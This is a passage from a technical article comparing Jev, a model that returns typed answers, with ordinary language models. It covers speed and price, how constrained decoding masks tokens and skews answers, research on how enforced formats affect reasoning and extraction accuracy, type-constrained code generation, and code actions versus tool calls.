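| JSON with line breaks and indentation | 28.1 | 0.997 s | 3.3 |
| JSON with a one-sentence reason | 52.8 | 1.637 s | 5.5 |
| Scoring the labels | none | 0.298 s | 1 |

The written formats fit the formula almost exactly, with T_read at 0.275 seconds and t_token at 25.8 milliseconds. For compact JSON, the formula gives 0.275 + 19.7 × 0.0258 = 0.783 seconds, and the measured time was 0.782. The scoring method took 0.298 seconds, of which the model spent 124 milliseconds reading and 169 milliseconds scoring, about the time it would have needed to write six or seven tokens. Switching to scoring would save a developer less than a tenth of a second per message if the model already returns bare labels, and more than a second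 if it also writes a reason, which scoring would not provide.

Scoring didn't make the model more accurate. It got all three fields right on 23 of the 47 messages when it wrote compact JSON and on 21 when it scored the labels. Both methods succeeded on the same 20 messages and failed on the same 23, so their results differed on only four. InsiderLLM suspected that scoring did worse because the right label in the third field depends on the other two, which parallel scoring can't take into account. But when the model got a second pass with its first two labels added to the input, the total stayed at 21. The only clear difference in reliability was that one of the 47 written answers broke the schema, while none of the scored ones did.

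The number of questions matters more than these three-field results suggest. Compact JSON took about 6.6 tokens per field, so a record with fifty fields would need about 330 tokens, which would take this model nearly 9 seconds to write. Scoring time would grow far more slowly because the fields share a pass. With a long input, scoring saves a smaller share of the total time. If a contract takes 5 seconds to read, a written answer of 20 tokens adds only half a second, so even instant scoring would save less than a tenth of the total.

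### The one-token alternative

Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, complained that TypeSafe's launch comparisons made the competing models write a JSON object to make a choice, which an ordinary model doesn't have to do. A developer can write the start of the reply, up to `"choice": "`, and have the model add only one token, chosen from the permitted options. The model then reads the punctuation and the field name in parallel, as part of its input. This reading pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the software can pick the most likely permitted one and stop. If an option is longer than one token, the developer could number it, although Goedecke hadn't tried this. The model can also process several questions together as a batch.

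The llama.cpp test supports this argument. For one token, its formula gives 0.275 + 0.026 = 0.301 seconds, close to the 0.298 seconds for scoring. This is an extrapolation, since the shortest format in the test averaged 4.5 tokens. Still, it suggests that a special typed model has almost no speed advantage on a single question over an ordinary model of the same size on the same hardware.

The gaps in TypeSafe's publicity are much larger. In the most widely quoted demonstration, Jev took 0.114 seconds and a competing model took 8.566, about 75 times as long, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). In the llama.cpp test, the model would have to write about 860 tokens for writing to take 75 times as long as scoring, and a short JSON record contains far fewer. Most of the gap in the demonstration therefore probably comes from something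 else, such as a larger competing model or a long chain of reasoning before the answer. A developer could avoid both by using a smaller model with its reasoning turned off, though this might reduce accuracy.

Goedecke suspects that other laboratories could copy Jev easily, but expects it to beat most ordinary models adapted in this way, because TypeSafe could train it for typed answers alone. Goedecke also points out that neither Jev nor an ordinary model restricted to a fixed list can invent an option, but both can pick the wrong one. If so, Jev's advantage in reliability has to come from the quality of its judgements and probabilities, since developers can get the speed and the fixed format elsewhere.

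### What is known of Jev's design

TypeSafe has published neither Jev's weights nor a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and limits. Almeida says that Jev has a new architecture and a "parallel sampler", which produces all the answers to a request in one query. According to TypeSafe AI's documentation, extra questions barely change the response time. Almeida calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Chat models are usually rewarded for replies that people prefer or answers that a program can verify, whereas TypeSafe says that its method aims for honest probabilities.

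Hume goes further, though only by inference, and proposes that Jev is a causal transformer, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Jev would process the state once and keep the intermediate results in memory. Each question would then form a separate branch that can read those results but not the other questions.

This sharing would greatly reduce the number of tokens the model processes. Suppose a developer asks 50 questions of 40 tokens each about a 2,000-token incident report. With fifty separate requests, the model would process 50 × (2,000 + 40) = 102,000 tokens. If the questions share the state, it would process 2,000 + 50 × 40 = 4,000 tokens.

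Hume also thinks Jev is probably a sparse mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's weights. This would help explain the low price, because it reduces the computation per token, but Hume calls it the least certain part of the reconstruction. Hume's design is also hard to distinguish from Goedecke's one-token method by response time, because both stop after the model has read the input.

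### Response times and prices

Almeida gives Jev's end-to-end response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds. Outside measurements fall within this range, but not near the bottom. Jevals recorded medians of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds in September. In *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2*, published on 1 October, Dubois (2026) got answers in 0.3 seconds, whether the request contained one question or four. Distance may explain part of the difference. TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its servers are, and a round trip from Europe to California takes about 150 milliseconds, not counting the model's processing time.

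On short tasks, Jev seems to be two or three times as fast as a small ordinary model and about eight times as fast as Claude Opus 5.5, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. On the support ticket about bounced payouts, Jevals timed Jev at 0.45 seconds and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which wrote its four answers as text, at 1.38. Fronset's *Sizing LLM Latency Budgets* gives a median of 0.99 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify a text's language, and Fronset's *Inference Latency Benchmarking* (2026) gives 0.86 seconds for GPT-5.4 Nano. Larger models are slower even on short tasks. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 took 3.6 seconds to score one piece of writing. TypeSafe's claim that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster compares it with frontier models, which by TypeSafe's figures take between 3 and 329 seconds to respond.

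Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. TypeSafe AI's October announcement of version 1.14.0, *Jev*, mentions no change in price. Vercel, a company that resells access to many models, let its customers use Jev for free until 25 September, according to its *Jev API, Pricing & Playground*. Bills from the first ten days may therefore understate Jev's cost. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove it isn't subsidising the price, though the company expects the price to fall.

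Jev's price advantage, like its speed advantage, depends on which model it is compared with. Botmonster Tech reports TypeSafe's claim that the input price of Claude Fable 5.1 is 238 times as high as Jev's. But OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano costs $0.05 per million input tokens, as Willison points out, so Jev is only 16% cheaper on input. With ordinary models, users also pay for output, typically at about five times the input rate, but a one-token answer adds very little to the cost.

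### Judging a million records

Suppose a company wants to find the refund requests among a million customer messages of 500 tokens each. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million tokens, the 500 million tokens would cost $21. A 50-token question sent with every message would add $2.10.

A program can be cheaper still, because a model has to write it only once. Suppose a code-generating model uses 50,000 output tokens on reasoning, drafts and a final script. At $50 per million output tokens, five times the highest input price that Almeida lists, this costs $2.50. If the script needs a tenth of a millisecond per record, an ordinary computer processes a million records in 100 seconds, at almost no cost. The script becomes cheaper than Jev after about 120,000 records.

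The table compares the model costs of several methods for the same million messages, excluding the cost of the question's text. It assumes that a script written for a single message takes 300 output tokens, at $1 to $50 per million tokens.

| Method | Model cost |
|---|---|
| Jev judges every message | $21 |
| GPT-5 Nano judges every message and writes one token | about $25 |
| A model writes one script for all the messages | $2.50 |
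| A model writes a new script for each message | $300 to $15,000, plus input |
| One script removes 90% of the messages and Jev judges the rest | $4.60 |

A model that writes a new script for every customer loses the savings from reuse. The customer also waits longer, because at the speed of the llama.cpp test, 300 tokens take about 8 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for scoring. The extra time and money make sense for an unusual case that needs several steps, such as finding a duplicate charge in another currency, but are wasted on a question that comes up a million times in the same form.

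The single script is the best choice only if code can compute the rule without judgement. Code can check whether the same card paid the same amount twice within 24 hours, but deciding whether a customer wants a refund takes judgement. A script that searches for the word "refund" would include "I don't want a refund, I want the thing to work" and miss "please send my money back". The model could add more phrases to the script, but customers would keep finding new ways to ask. The script would still cost very little to run, but it would repeat the same mistakes on every run.

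For some rules, code is the better choice even if cost doesn't matter. According to Botmonster Tech, TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. A developer who wants to know whether an order is more than 30 days old should use code to subtract the order date from today's date.

At these prices, the model is often the smallest expense. In many companies, half an hour of a developer's time costs more than a single $21 Jev run, so writing and checking a script to avoid that run may lose money. But if the company has a million new messages every day, Jev costs about $7,700 a year, and an hour or two spent on a script is easy to justify.

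Jev's rate limits may be a bigger obstacle than its price. In September, TypeSafe allowed 1,200 requests per minute and 250,000 tokens per second, and warned that the limits could change without notice. At one message per request, a million messages take about 14 hours. The developer could put 25 messages in each request, with a separate question about each, and finish in 33 minutes, or a little longer with the text of the questions. But Jev would then have to find the right message among 25 for each question, and TypeSafe says that Jev becomes less reliable as the input gets longer.

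Typed answers can also be reused. Dubois wrote 28 test requests for a car-rental assistant, sent each to Jev once, and stored the probabilities. Ordinary code could then apply different routing rules to the stored answers without further calls. Similarly, a company that has paid $21 for a million probabilities can raise its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 and see the effect immediately, but it has to pay again if it rewords the question.

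### Programs that call a typed model

Generated code and typed answers work well together when only part of a rule needs judgement. A code-generating model could write this loop for the refund messages:

```python
for m in messages:
    if charged_recently(m.customer) and asks_for_refund(m.text) > 0.9:
        send_to_refund_team(m)
```

The function `charged_recently` looks up a date in the billing records, while `asks_for_refund` sends a question to Jev. Python evaluates the condition after `and` only if the one before it is true, so the company pays for a judgement only when the customer has a recent charge. If one in ten of a million messages passes this check, Jev judges 100,000 messages for $2.10. At 1,200 requests per minute, this takes 83 minutes instead of 14 hours. If a developer swapped the two conditions, the program would give the same results, but the calls to Jev would cost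 ten times as much.

Willison has tried a similar division of work for search. An inexpensive text-matching algorithm finds about 100 likely results, and Jev then scores them for relevance. Because Jev scores only these results, the cost of scoring doesn't grow with the size of the collection. However, Jev can't recover a relevant document that the matching algorithm misses.

A program that calls Jev can also waste most of Jev's speed. If each of twenty questions depends on the previous answer, the program has to make twenty calls in a row, which take 9 seconds at 0.45 seconds each. Twenty independent questions can go in one request and take about as long as one. Developers can sometimes avoid the wait by sending follow-up questions before they know which one they will need. Goedecke describes this in TypeSafe's demonstration of Jev playing the video game Doom. The program can ask in one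 request what the current goal should be and which key to press under each possible goal, then ignore the answers that don't apply. Jev makes about ten decisions a second in this demonstration, at a cost of roughly $7 an hour.

Parallel questions can also fix a badly framed decision without making the user wait longer. In the car-rental assistant that Dubois built, Jev chooses which specialist agent, each an ordinary language model, should answer a customer. One customer asked about both the price of a convertible and whether the weather in Nice would be good enough for one. A Choice question can return only one specialist, and Jev picked the general agent with a probability of 0.44, giving the weather agent 0.04. Dubois then added a yes/no question for each specialist subject. Jev gave 0.91 for weather, 0.85 for cost and 0.69 for reservations, in the same 0.3 seconds as before.

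In a system like this one, however, the customer still has to wait for the agents to write their replies. If writing takes 3 seconds, replacing a 1-second router with a 0.3-second one shortens the total wait by only about 18%, from 4 seconds to 3.3.

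## Experiments on forcing a general model into a fixed format

Constrained decoding can make an ordinary language model return typed answers with almost no format errors, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the answers worse. They have often compared different things, since some experiments only describe the format in the prompt, others block every token that would break it, and some don't let the model reason before it answers.

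### How constrained decoding works

Suppose the model has to complete a record that begins `{"refund_requested": ` with a Boolean. The software around the model repeats five steps for every token:

1. It updates the parser state, which records how far the text has got through the grammar. Here, a Boolean comes next.
2. It works out the admissible tokens, those after which a valid record is still possible. The token `true` is admissible and `probably` isn't.
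3. It takes the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and sets the inadmissible ones to zero. This step is the mask.
4. It renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. If the model gave `true` 0.30, `false` 0.10 and everything else 0.60, the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.
5. It samples a token from the new probabilities and appends it to the text.

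Let p(t | h) be the model's probability for token t after the text h, and let α(h) be the total probability of all the admissible tokens. Masking gives each admissible token the probability

q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h)

and every other token zero.

The text can therefore always be completed as a valid record, and the software allows the end token only when the record is complete. Any record that the model finishes has the right form. But if the schema permits a list or a string of any length, the model can keep writing until it reaches its token limit, and the developer gets an incomplete record.

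### How masking can change the answer

The mask depends on whether a valid continuation exists, but not on how probable that continuation is. Suppose a schema for complaints permits two labels, "duplicate shipment" and "double billing", and a customer complains about paying twice. The model's most likely label is "duplicate charge", which isn't on the list. It starts with "duplicate" with probability 0.9 and with "double" with probability 0.1. After "duplicate", it writes "charge" 99% of the time and "shipment" 1% of the time. After "double", it always writes "billing". (Assume that each word is one token.)

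The correct method is to calculate the probability of each label, given that the model writes a permitted one. Out of 1,000 unrestricted attempts, about 900 would start with "duplicate", and only 9 of those would end in "shipment". The other 100 would all be "double billing". So "duplicate shipment" makes up 9 of the 109 permitted answers, or about 8%.

Step-by-step masking, by contrast, produces a shipping complaint in 90% of cases. Both first words can lead to a permitted label, so the mask allows both, and the model writes "duplicate" 90% of the time. The mask then blocks "charge", which leaves "shipment" as the only option. If the company's software always takes the most likely token, it produces a shipping complaint every time.

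Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the general rule that masking gives a valid output x the probability p(x) divided by the product of α over all its steps. Correct conditioning divides p(x) by the same number for every valid output. Masking therefore favours outputs that pass through steps where α is low, such as the step from "duplicate" to "shipment". A low α doesn't cause this bias if all valid outputs share it. For example, if every record in a schema starts with a brace, forcing the model to write the brace doesn't favour one record over another.

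The software could sample freely and throw away invalid outputs. This gives the correct probabilities, but takes about nine attempts per valid answer in the example and could take thousands for a long record. Sequential Monte Carlo sampling approximates those probabilities with less computation. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that two teams applied it to language models in 2025. The software runs several partial outputs side by side, masks each one, and multiplies its weight by α at every step. Occasionally, it drops outputs with low weights and copies those with high weights.

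Suppose the software runs ten copies, and nine start with "duplicate" and one with "double". After the second word, the nine have a weight of 0.01 each and the other has a weight of 1. The share of "duplicate shipment" is then 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%, as it should be. But there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten copies starts with "double", and then the method can't recover the better label. Running more copies reduces this risk but takes more computation.

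With only two labels, the developer has easier options. The software can compute the probability of each complete label and compare 0.009 with 0.1. The developer can also list the permitted labels in the prompt, which should make a capable model much less likely to start on "duplicate charge".

### Room to reason

The argument about whether formats damage reasoning grew in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues. According to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the study found that strict formats lowered performance on reasoning tasks by 10% to 30%, partly because a model in JSON mode may have to fill in the answer before it finishes reasoning. The makers of Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding, replied that the study had used worse prompts for the structured answers than for the free ones. In their own tests with better prompts, structured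 answers did at least as well. Both sides used models that are now obsolete, but later experiments have tested their explanations separately.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested the effect of leaving room for reasoning in the schema. Four models attempted 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Fan requested the formats without masking any tokens. GPT-4o got 56% right when it reasoned in ordinary text, but 17% when it had to return a JSON record containing only the answer. Adding a field for reasoning before the answer raised this to 59%, so the JSON itself did not lower its accuracy.

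More elaborate schemas did lower scores. Fan's largest schema had fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, a list of steps with checks, and the answer. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 62% to 34% with this schema. When Fan asked for the same content in prose, the model scored 54%, which suggests that most of the loss came from the format and not from the longer instructions.

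Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell even further, from 89% to 53%, mainly because nearly half of its answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy recovered to 84%. Lee and colleagues used much simpler schemas, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and found no loss of accuracy for the same model.

Fan concludes that stronger models have enough spare capacity to handle a format without losing accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores support this, at about 89% in both JSON and free text. However, when Fan later repeated a test of the largest schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's scores in the other formats stayed the same. If so, a company that relies on a hosted model has to keep retesting it.

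### Is it the prompt or the mask?

Lee and colleagues tested separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. They gave ten models problems in competition mathematics, graduate science and logic, and requested answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. In one condition the prompt only described the format, and in another the software also enforced it by masking tokens. Across six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed the effect without masking.

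Reddy and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion weights on MATH-500, the set of mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues also used:

| Model size | Plain prompt | Prompt describes JSON | Prompt and mask | Loss from masking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 14.6 points |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 26.4 |
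| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 16.9 |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 27.6 |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 9.4 |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 23.2 |

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues' average covers four formats and three kinds of task. On MATH-500 in JSON, asking for the format lowered their six open models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 4.3. For the smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, masking lowered the score by 10.9 points. So masking does more damage on mathematics in JSON than their overall average suggests, though still much less than Reddy and colleagues measured.

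Scoring may explain part of the remaining gap. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching kept missing correct answers because of the markup around them, which made formats look worse than they were, so they had another language model judge the mathematics instead. Reddy and colleagues compared final answers with a reference. If their method also missed some correct answers, their figures overstate how much masking reduces accuracy. Reddy and colleagues also used older models.

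In one experiment, masking sharply reduced accuracy, and invalid JSON was not the cause. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-weight model to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt described the format or a mask enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with the mask. In one case, the masked model turned a request for a 30-minute meeting into a 180-minute entry, although the date, time, attendee and topic were right.

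Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 had only the duration wrong. If masking had damaged the model's reasoning in general, the errors should have spread over more fields. The pattern looks more like a fault in how this model, schema and decoder together handled the duration. It's still a serious warning for developers, because a calendar program would accept all 104 entries.

Newer commercial models handle fixed formats better. Lee and colleagues found that JSON caused little or no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 Nano, even when software enforced it. On logic puzzles, a template sometimes helped by making the models work through the clues in order. But GPT-5.4 Nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. With one of the XML prompts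 it scored 29.5%, compared with 86.7% for its predecessor. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

### What free reasoning recovers

The simplest remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and impose the format afterwards. In Reddy and colleagues' version, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first writes an unrestricted draft. The software then adds the draft to the prompt, and the model writes the final record under a mask. A worked solution in the prompt makes the right values far more likely, so the mask has less to change.

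Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. When the model had to write `{"answer": "…"}` immediately, it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it could write a draft first, it answered 14, which is correct. They describe the first result as a distortion caused by masking, but the format also left the model no room to do the second half of the calculation, and correct conditioning wouldn't have added any.

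On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drafting raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.24% to 39.04% for a 1-billion-weight model and from 86.43% to 95.15% for a 14-billion-weight model. On average, a majority vote over 13 constrained answers got 73% of the problems right, compared with 78% for a single answer with a draft.

The table compares ordinary text, an immediate answer in the required format, and free reasoning followed by formatting. Fan's results come from prompts alone, while Reddy and colleagues used a mask for the formatted answers.

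| Model and test | Ordinary text | Format at once | Reasoning first, then format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, hardest MATH problems (Fan) | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hardest MATH problems (Fan) | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| 1.5B model, MATH-500 (Reddy and colleagues) | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 14B model, MATH-500 (Reddy and colleagues) | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Fan's models recovered most of their losses. Reddy and colleagues' models recovered less, from about a third of the loss for the 7B model to three quarters for the 1.5B model. The 14B model solved 76% of the problems in ordinary text, so its drafts probably contained many right answers that didn't appear in the final records or that the scoring missed.

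Lee and colleagues tested two remedies on their open models. In the first, the model answered freely in one call and reformatted its answer in a second. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in 2. In the second, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This improved results in 43 combinations and worsened them in 11. Neither remedy fully restored the quality of essays and other open-ended writing in LaTeX, and the scratchpad sometimes lowered it.

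Formatted answers were shorter than free answers to the same questions in 71% of cases. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the answer much shorter or much longer. This fits the idea that the format does harm mainly by changing how much working the model writes down.

Reasoning in free text takes up the time that a typed answer saves. At the speed InsiderLLM measured, a 250-token draft would add more than six seconds. All of these experiments used models trained to write text, so the losses they found may not apply to models trained only for typed answers.

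### Right answers that software can't read

A program cannot use some of the correct answers that a model gives in free text. In Ray's largest experiment, three small models answered 1,000 short problems each, and enforcing a schema lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the right answers without enforcement were in broken or unsuitable JSON, and only 12.0% of all answers were both right and usable. For a program that rejects malformed records, enforcement therefore lowered accuracy by one percentage point rather than nearly nine.

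Enforcing the format had a larger effect on the errors. It raised the share of all outputs that were valid records with a wrong answer from 49.5% to 88.9%. The program would have caught many of the failures without enforcement, but almost none with it. A developer who can retry failed requests or send them to a person may prefer failures the program can catch.

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a short handwritten prompt asking for JSON. It solved 95.7% of the GSM8K problems, but none of its answers were usable because it wrapped every record in Markdown code fences, the marks that format code in a chat window, which the researchers' JSON parser rejected. Google's Gemma 2 also added the fences and solved 88.4% of the problems, again with no usable answers.

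Galeone and colleagues, who work for the software company Alomana, present this as a case for their own tool, which uses a stronger model to rewrite the prompt over several rounds. The tool raised the share of answers that were both correct and usable to between 84% and 95%. For GPT-4o and Gemma, though, a few lines of code to remove the fences would have solved most of the problem. The researchers themselves used a backup parser to recover and count the answers.

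Their experiment also makes constrained decoding look worse than it usually is, because the prompts in the masked runs didn't describe the format. In those runs, the three open models produced usable right answers only 15% to 52% of the time and took several times as long as with no format. Lee and colleagues chose not to test a mask without a description because that combination produces incoherent text. When Ray described the calendar format in the prompt, adding a mask increased the response time only from 1.63 to 1.69 seconds. The wrong durations show that a description doesn't guarantee correct values, but a developer should at least include one.

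### Valid records with wrong values

Many business tasks involve copying facts out of a document, with no calculation. Even in these tasks, a model that follows the schema almost perfectly can get many values wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (SOB; Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, then compared every value they returned with a checked answer. It has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on scanned documents and 115 based on meetings. The models received the scans and recordings as transcripts, so errors in reading images or recognising speech did not affect the results.

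On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.9% of records. It got 82.5% of the individual values right, but got every value right in only 48.6% of records. The best result for individual values was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35" in a record that still fitted the schema.

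The scoring is strict, which makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. "United States" counts as wrong if the expected value is "American", and so does a correct list in a different order. When a record breaks the schema, all of its values count as wrong. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4 scores 88.7% on the Wikipedia passages, and the best score on meetings is 46.4%. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which makes one of the models in the ranking, but that model came sixth overall and doesn't affect the main finding.

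Enforcing the schema hardly changed the accuracy of the values. When Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meetings, accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of valid records rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but only 27.0% of the values were right. These errors come from misreading long conversations and have little to do with the format. Singh and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever they could, so their results don't show whether free reasoning would have helped.

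### Constraints on programs

A mask can also enforce the grammar of a programming language, but models seldom break the grammar of a popular one. Only about 6% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, are syntax errors. The other 94% break the type rules, so Mündler and colleagues built a type checker into the decoding loop in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025).

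Mündler and colleagues built software that accepts each token only if the program so far can still be completed with correct types. Suppose `refund` takes a number and the model has written `refund(order.date`. The software can't reject this yet, because adding `.getTime()` would turn the date into a number, but it does prevent the model from closing the bracket straight away. They reported that this more than halved compilation errors and produced more programs that worked.

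Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, retested the method with the same six models, running each condition ten times. In nearly every case, the models passed the tests more often without constraints. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% without constraints and 72.3% with them.

The researchers blame the gap mainly on the checker's rejection of some correct programs. TypeScript lets a function call another function defined further down the file, but the checker doesn't support this. In one problem, the model was about to call `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined later. The mask blocked the name after `is`, so the model wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong results. In other cases, the model repeated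 itself until it ran out of time. The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that one model had written without constraints.

Training on the checker's verdicts raised Qwen's constrained score to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints. Crashes in the checking software caused some of the original drop in score, and better engineering could fix them.

To test a checker that accepts every correct file, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They counted how often the model's file exactly matched the expected one:

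| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | Grammar that forbids a space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most and made no difference to the largest, which rarely made syntax errors. Forbidding the space before the equals sign caused most of the largest model's runs to time out, because the model nearly always writes that space, even though it doesn't affect what a TOML file means. Forbidding comments, which the model rarely needed, did no harm. Developers should therefore check how a model normally writes before forbidding any part of a language.

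ChopChop, a system by Nagy and colleagues, lets programmers write rules about a program's structure and meaning, and blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete a program that follows them. They used it to enforce type safety and equivalence to a reference program. Because of Rice's theorem, though, a practical token mask for a rich enough language must let through some programs that break the rules or block some that follow them.

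Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, chose a narrower goal that a mask can achieve exactly. Their decode-time grammars prevent a program from referring to things that don't exist, such as an undeclared variable or a column that isn't in the database. An ordinary grammar can't do this because it accepts any well-formed name. Their software keeps a list of the names available at each point and adds each variable when the model declares it. Wherever the program needs an existing name, the mask permits only suitable names from the list.

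In one example, a small model had to name a block of memory for a matrix calculation. An ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the start of the name, and the model named a block that didn't exist. With the decode-time grammar, it could name only blocks it had declared. On a set of database queries, the share that returned the expected result rose from 76% to 100%. The method generated about 17% fewer tokens per second than decoding without constraints.

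The model still chooses which calculations to perform and in what order, so it keeps most of the freedom that makes code useful. It can also still pick the wrong name from the list. If a billing database has one column for an order's price and another for the amount charged, a refund script may read the wrong one, and the mask will allow it because both exist.

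## Experiments comparing code actions with typed tool calls

Several research teams have tested the same model on the same task, once with typed tool calls and once with code actions, which are short programs that call the same functions. These experiments come closest to a direct test of how generality affects reliability. Neither condition resembles Jev, though, because an ordinary language model writes both the calls and the programs token by token.

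### Thirty suppliers, two ways

Suppose a company wants to find the cheapest pump among thirty suppliers that quote in different currencies. The model has two tools. `get_quote` returns one supplier's quote, a record of about 400 tokens with the price, currency, stock and delivery terms. `to_dollars` converts an amount to dollars and returns about 10 tokens.

A model that makes one call at a time needs 60 calls, two for each supplier (a quote and a conversion). It then needs one more turn, meaning one request to the model and its reply, to give the answer. The software adds each result to the conversation, which it sends back to the model on every later turn.

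Many models can also send several calls in one turn. Such a model could request all thirty quotes in one turn, use the prices to request all thirty conversions in the next, and then answer.

As a code action, the model writes this:

```python
costs = {}
for s in suppliers:
    q = get_quote(s, "pump")
    costs[s] = to_dollars(q["price"], q["currency"])
best = min(costs, key=costs.get)
print(best, costs[best])
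```

The software runs all 60 calls and gives the model one line of output.

| Method | Model turns | Tool results the model receives, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| One call at a time | 61 | 381,000 tokens |
| Calls grouped where possible | 3 | 24,300 tokens |
| One script | 2 | about 20 tokens |

The methods also fail in different ways. With tool calls, the model has to copy thirty prices into thirty conversions and then find the smallest result itself. A Python script does both exactly, but it uses only two fields of each quote. If the cheapest supplier has no stock or quotes delivery in eight months, the script will still recommend it, whereas a model that reads the whole record may notice the problem.

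### CodeAct and its successors

Most of this work goes back to CodeAct, which *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested on 17 models. In the first test, each task needed only one call, so code had no use for loops or variables. One version of GPT-4 got 76.7% of these right in Python and 82.7% in JSON. The second test had 82 harder tasks that usually needed several tools. The same model solved 74.4% of them with code and 52.4% with JSON. It also took fewer turns with code, averaging 5.5 instead of 7.6. For this model, the advantage of code came from combining calls, since Python syntax alone made it slightly worse. The limit of ten turns per task probably widened the gap, because the model would reach the limit more often with JSON.

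Code matched or beat the other formats for 12 of the 17 models. Weak models gained little from using code. No open model solved more than 16% of the harder tasks in any format, and Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%).

Writing code also helps a much stronger model. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots through actions such as moving the arm or closing the gripper. The model either called these actions as tools or wrote Python that called them. Across 700 tasks, writing code raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.7%. On the tasks both versions solved, it cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

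Code solved 96 tasks that tool calling failed, but failed 36 that tool calling solved. Each version tried each task only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. The two interfaces also differed in more than format. Tool calling returned camera images after every movement, while the Python version returned only the images that the program requested. Both had the same limit on model calls, but a script can perform many robot actions within one call.

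In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the usual tools of two programming assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a single tool that runs code. The usual tools already included a command line, so the assistants could run programs in every condition. Pass rates hardly changed, staying within three percentage points on both computation tasks and repairs to real software. Costs varied more, from 24.6% lower to 14.4% higher than the cheapest alternative, though only two of the four differences were statistically significant.

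### What Cloudflare and Anthropic published

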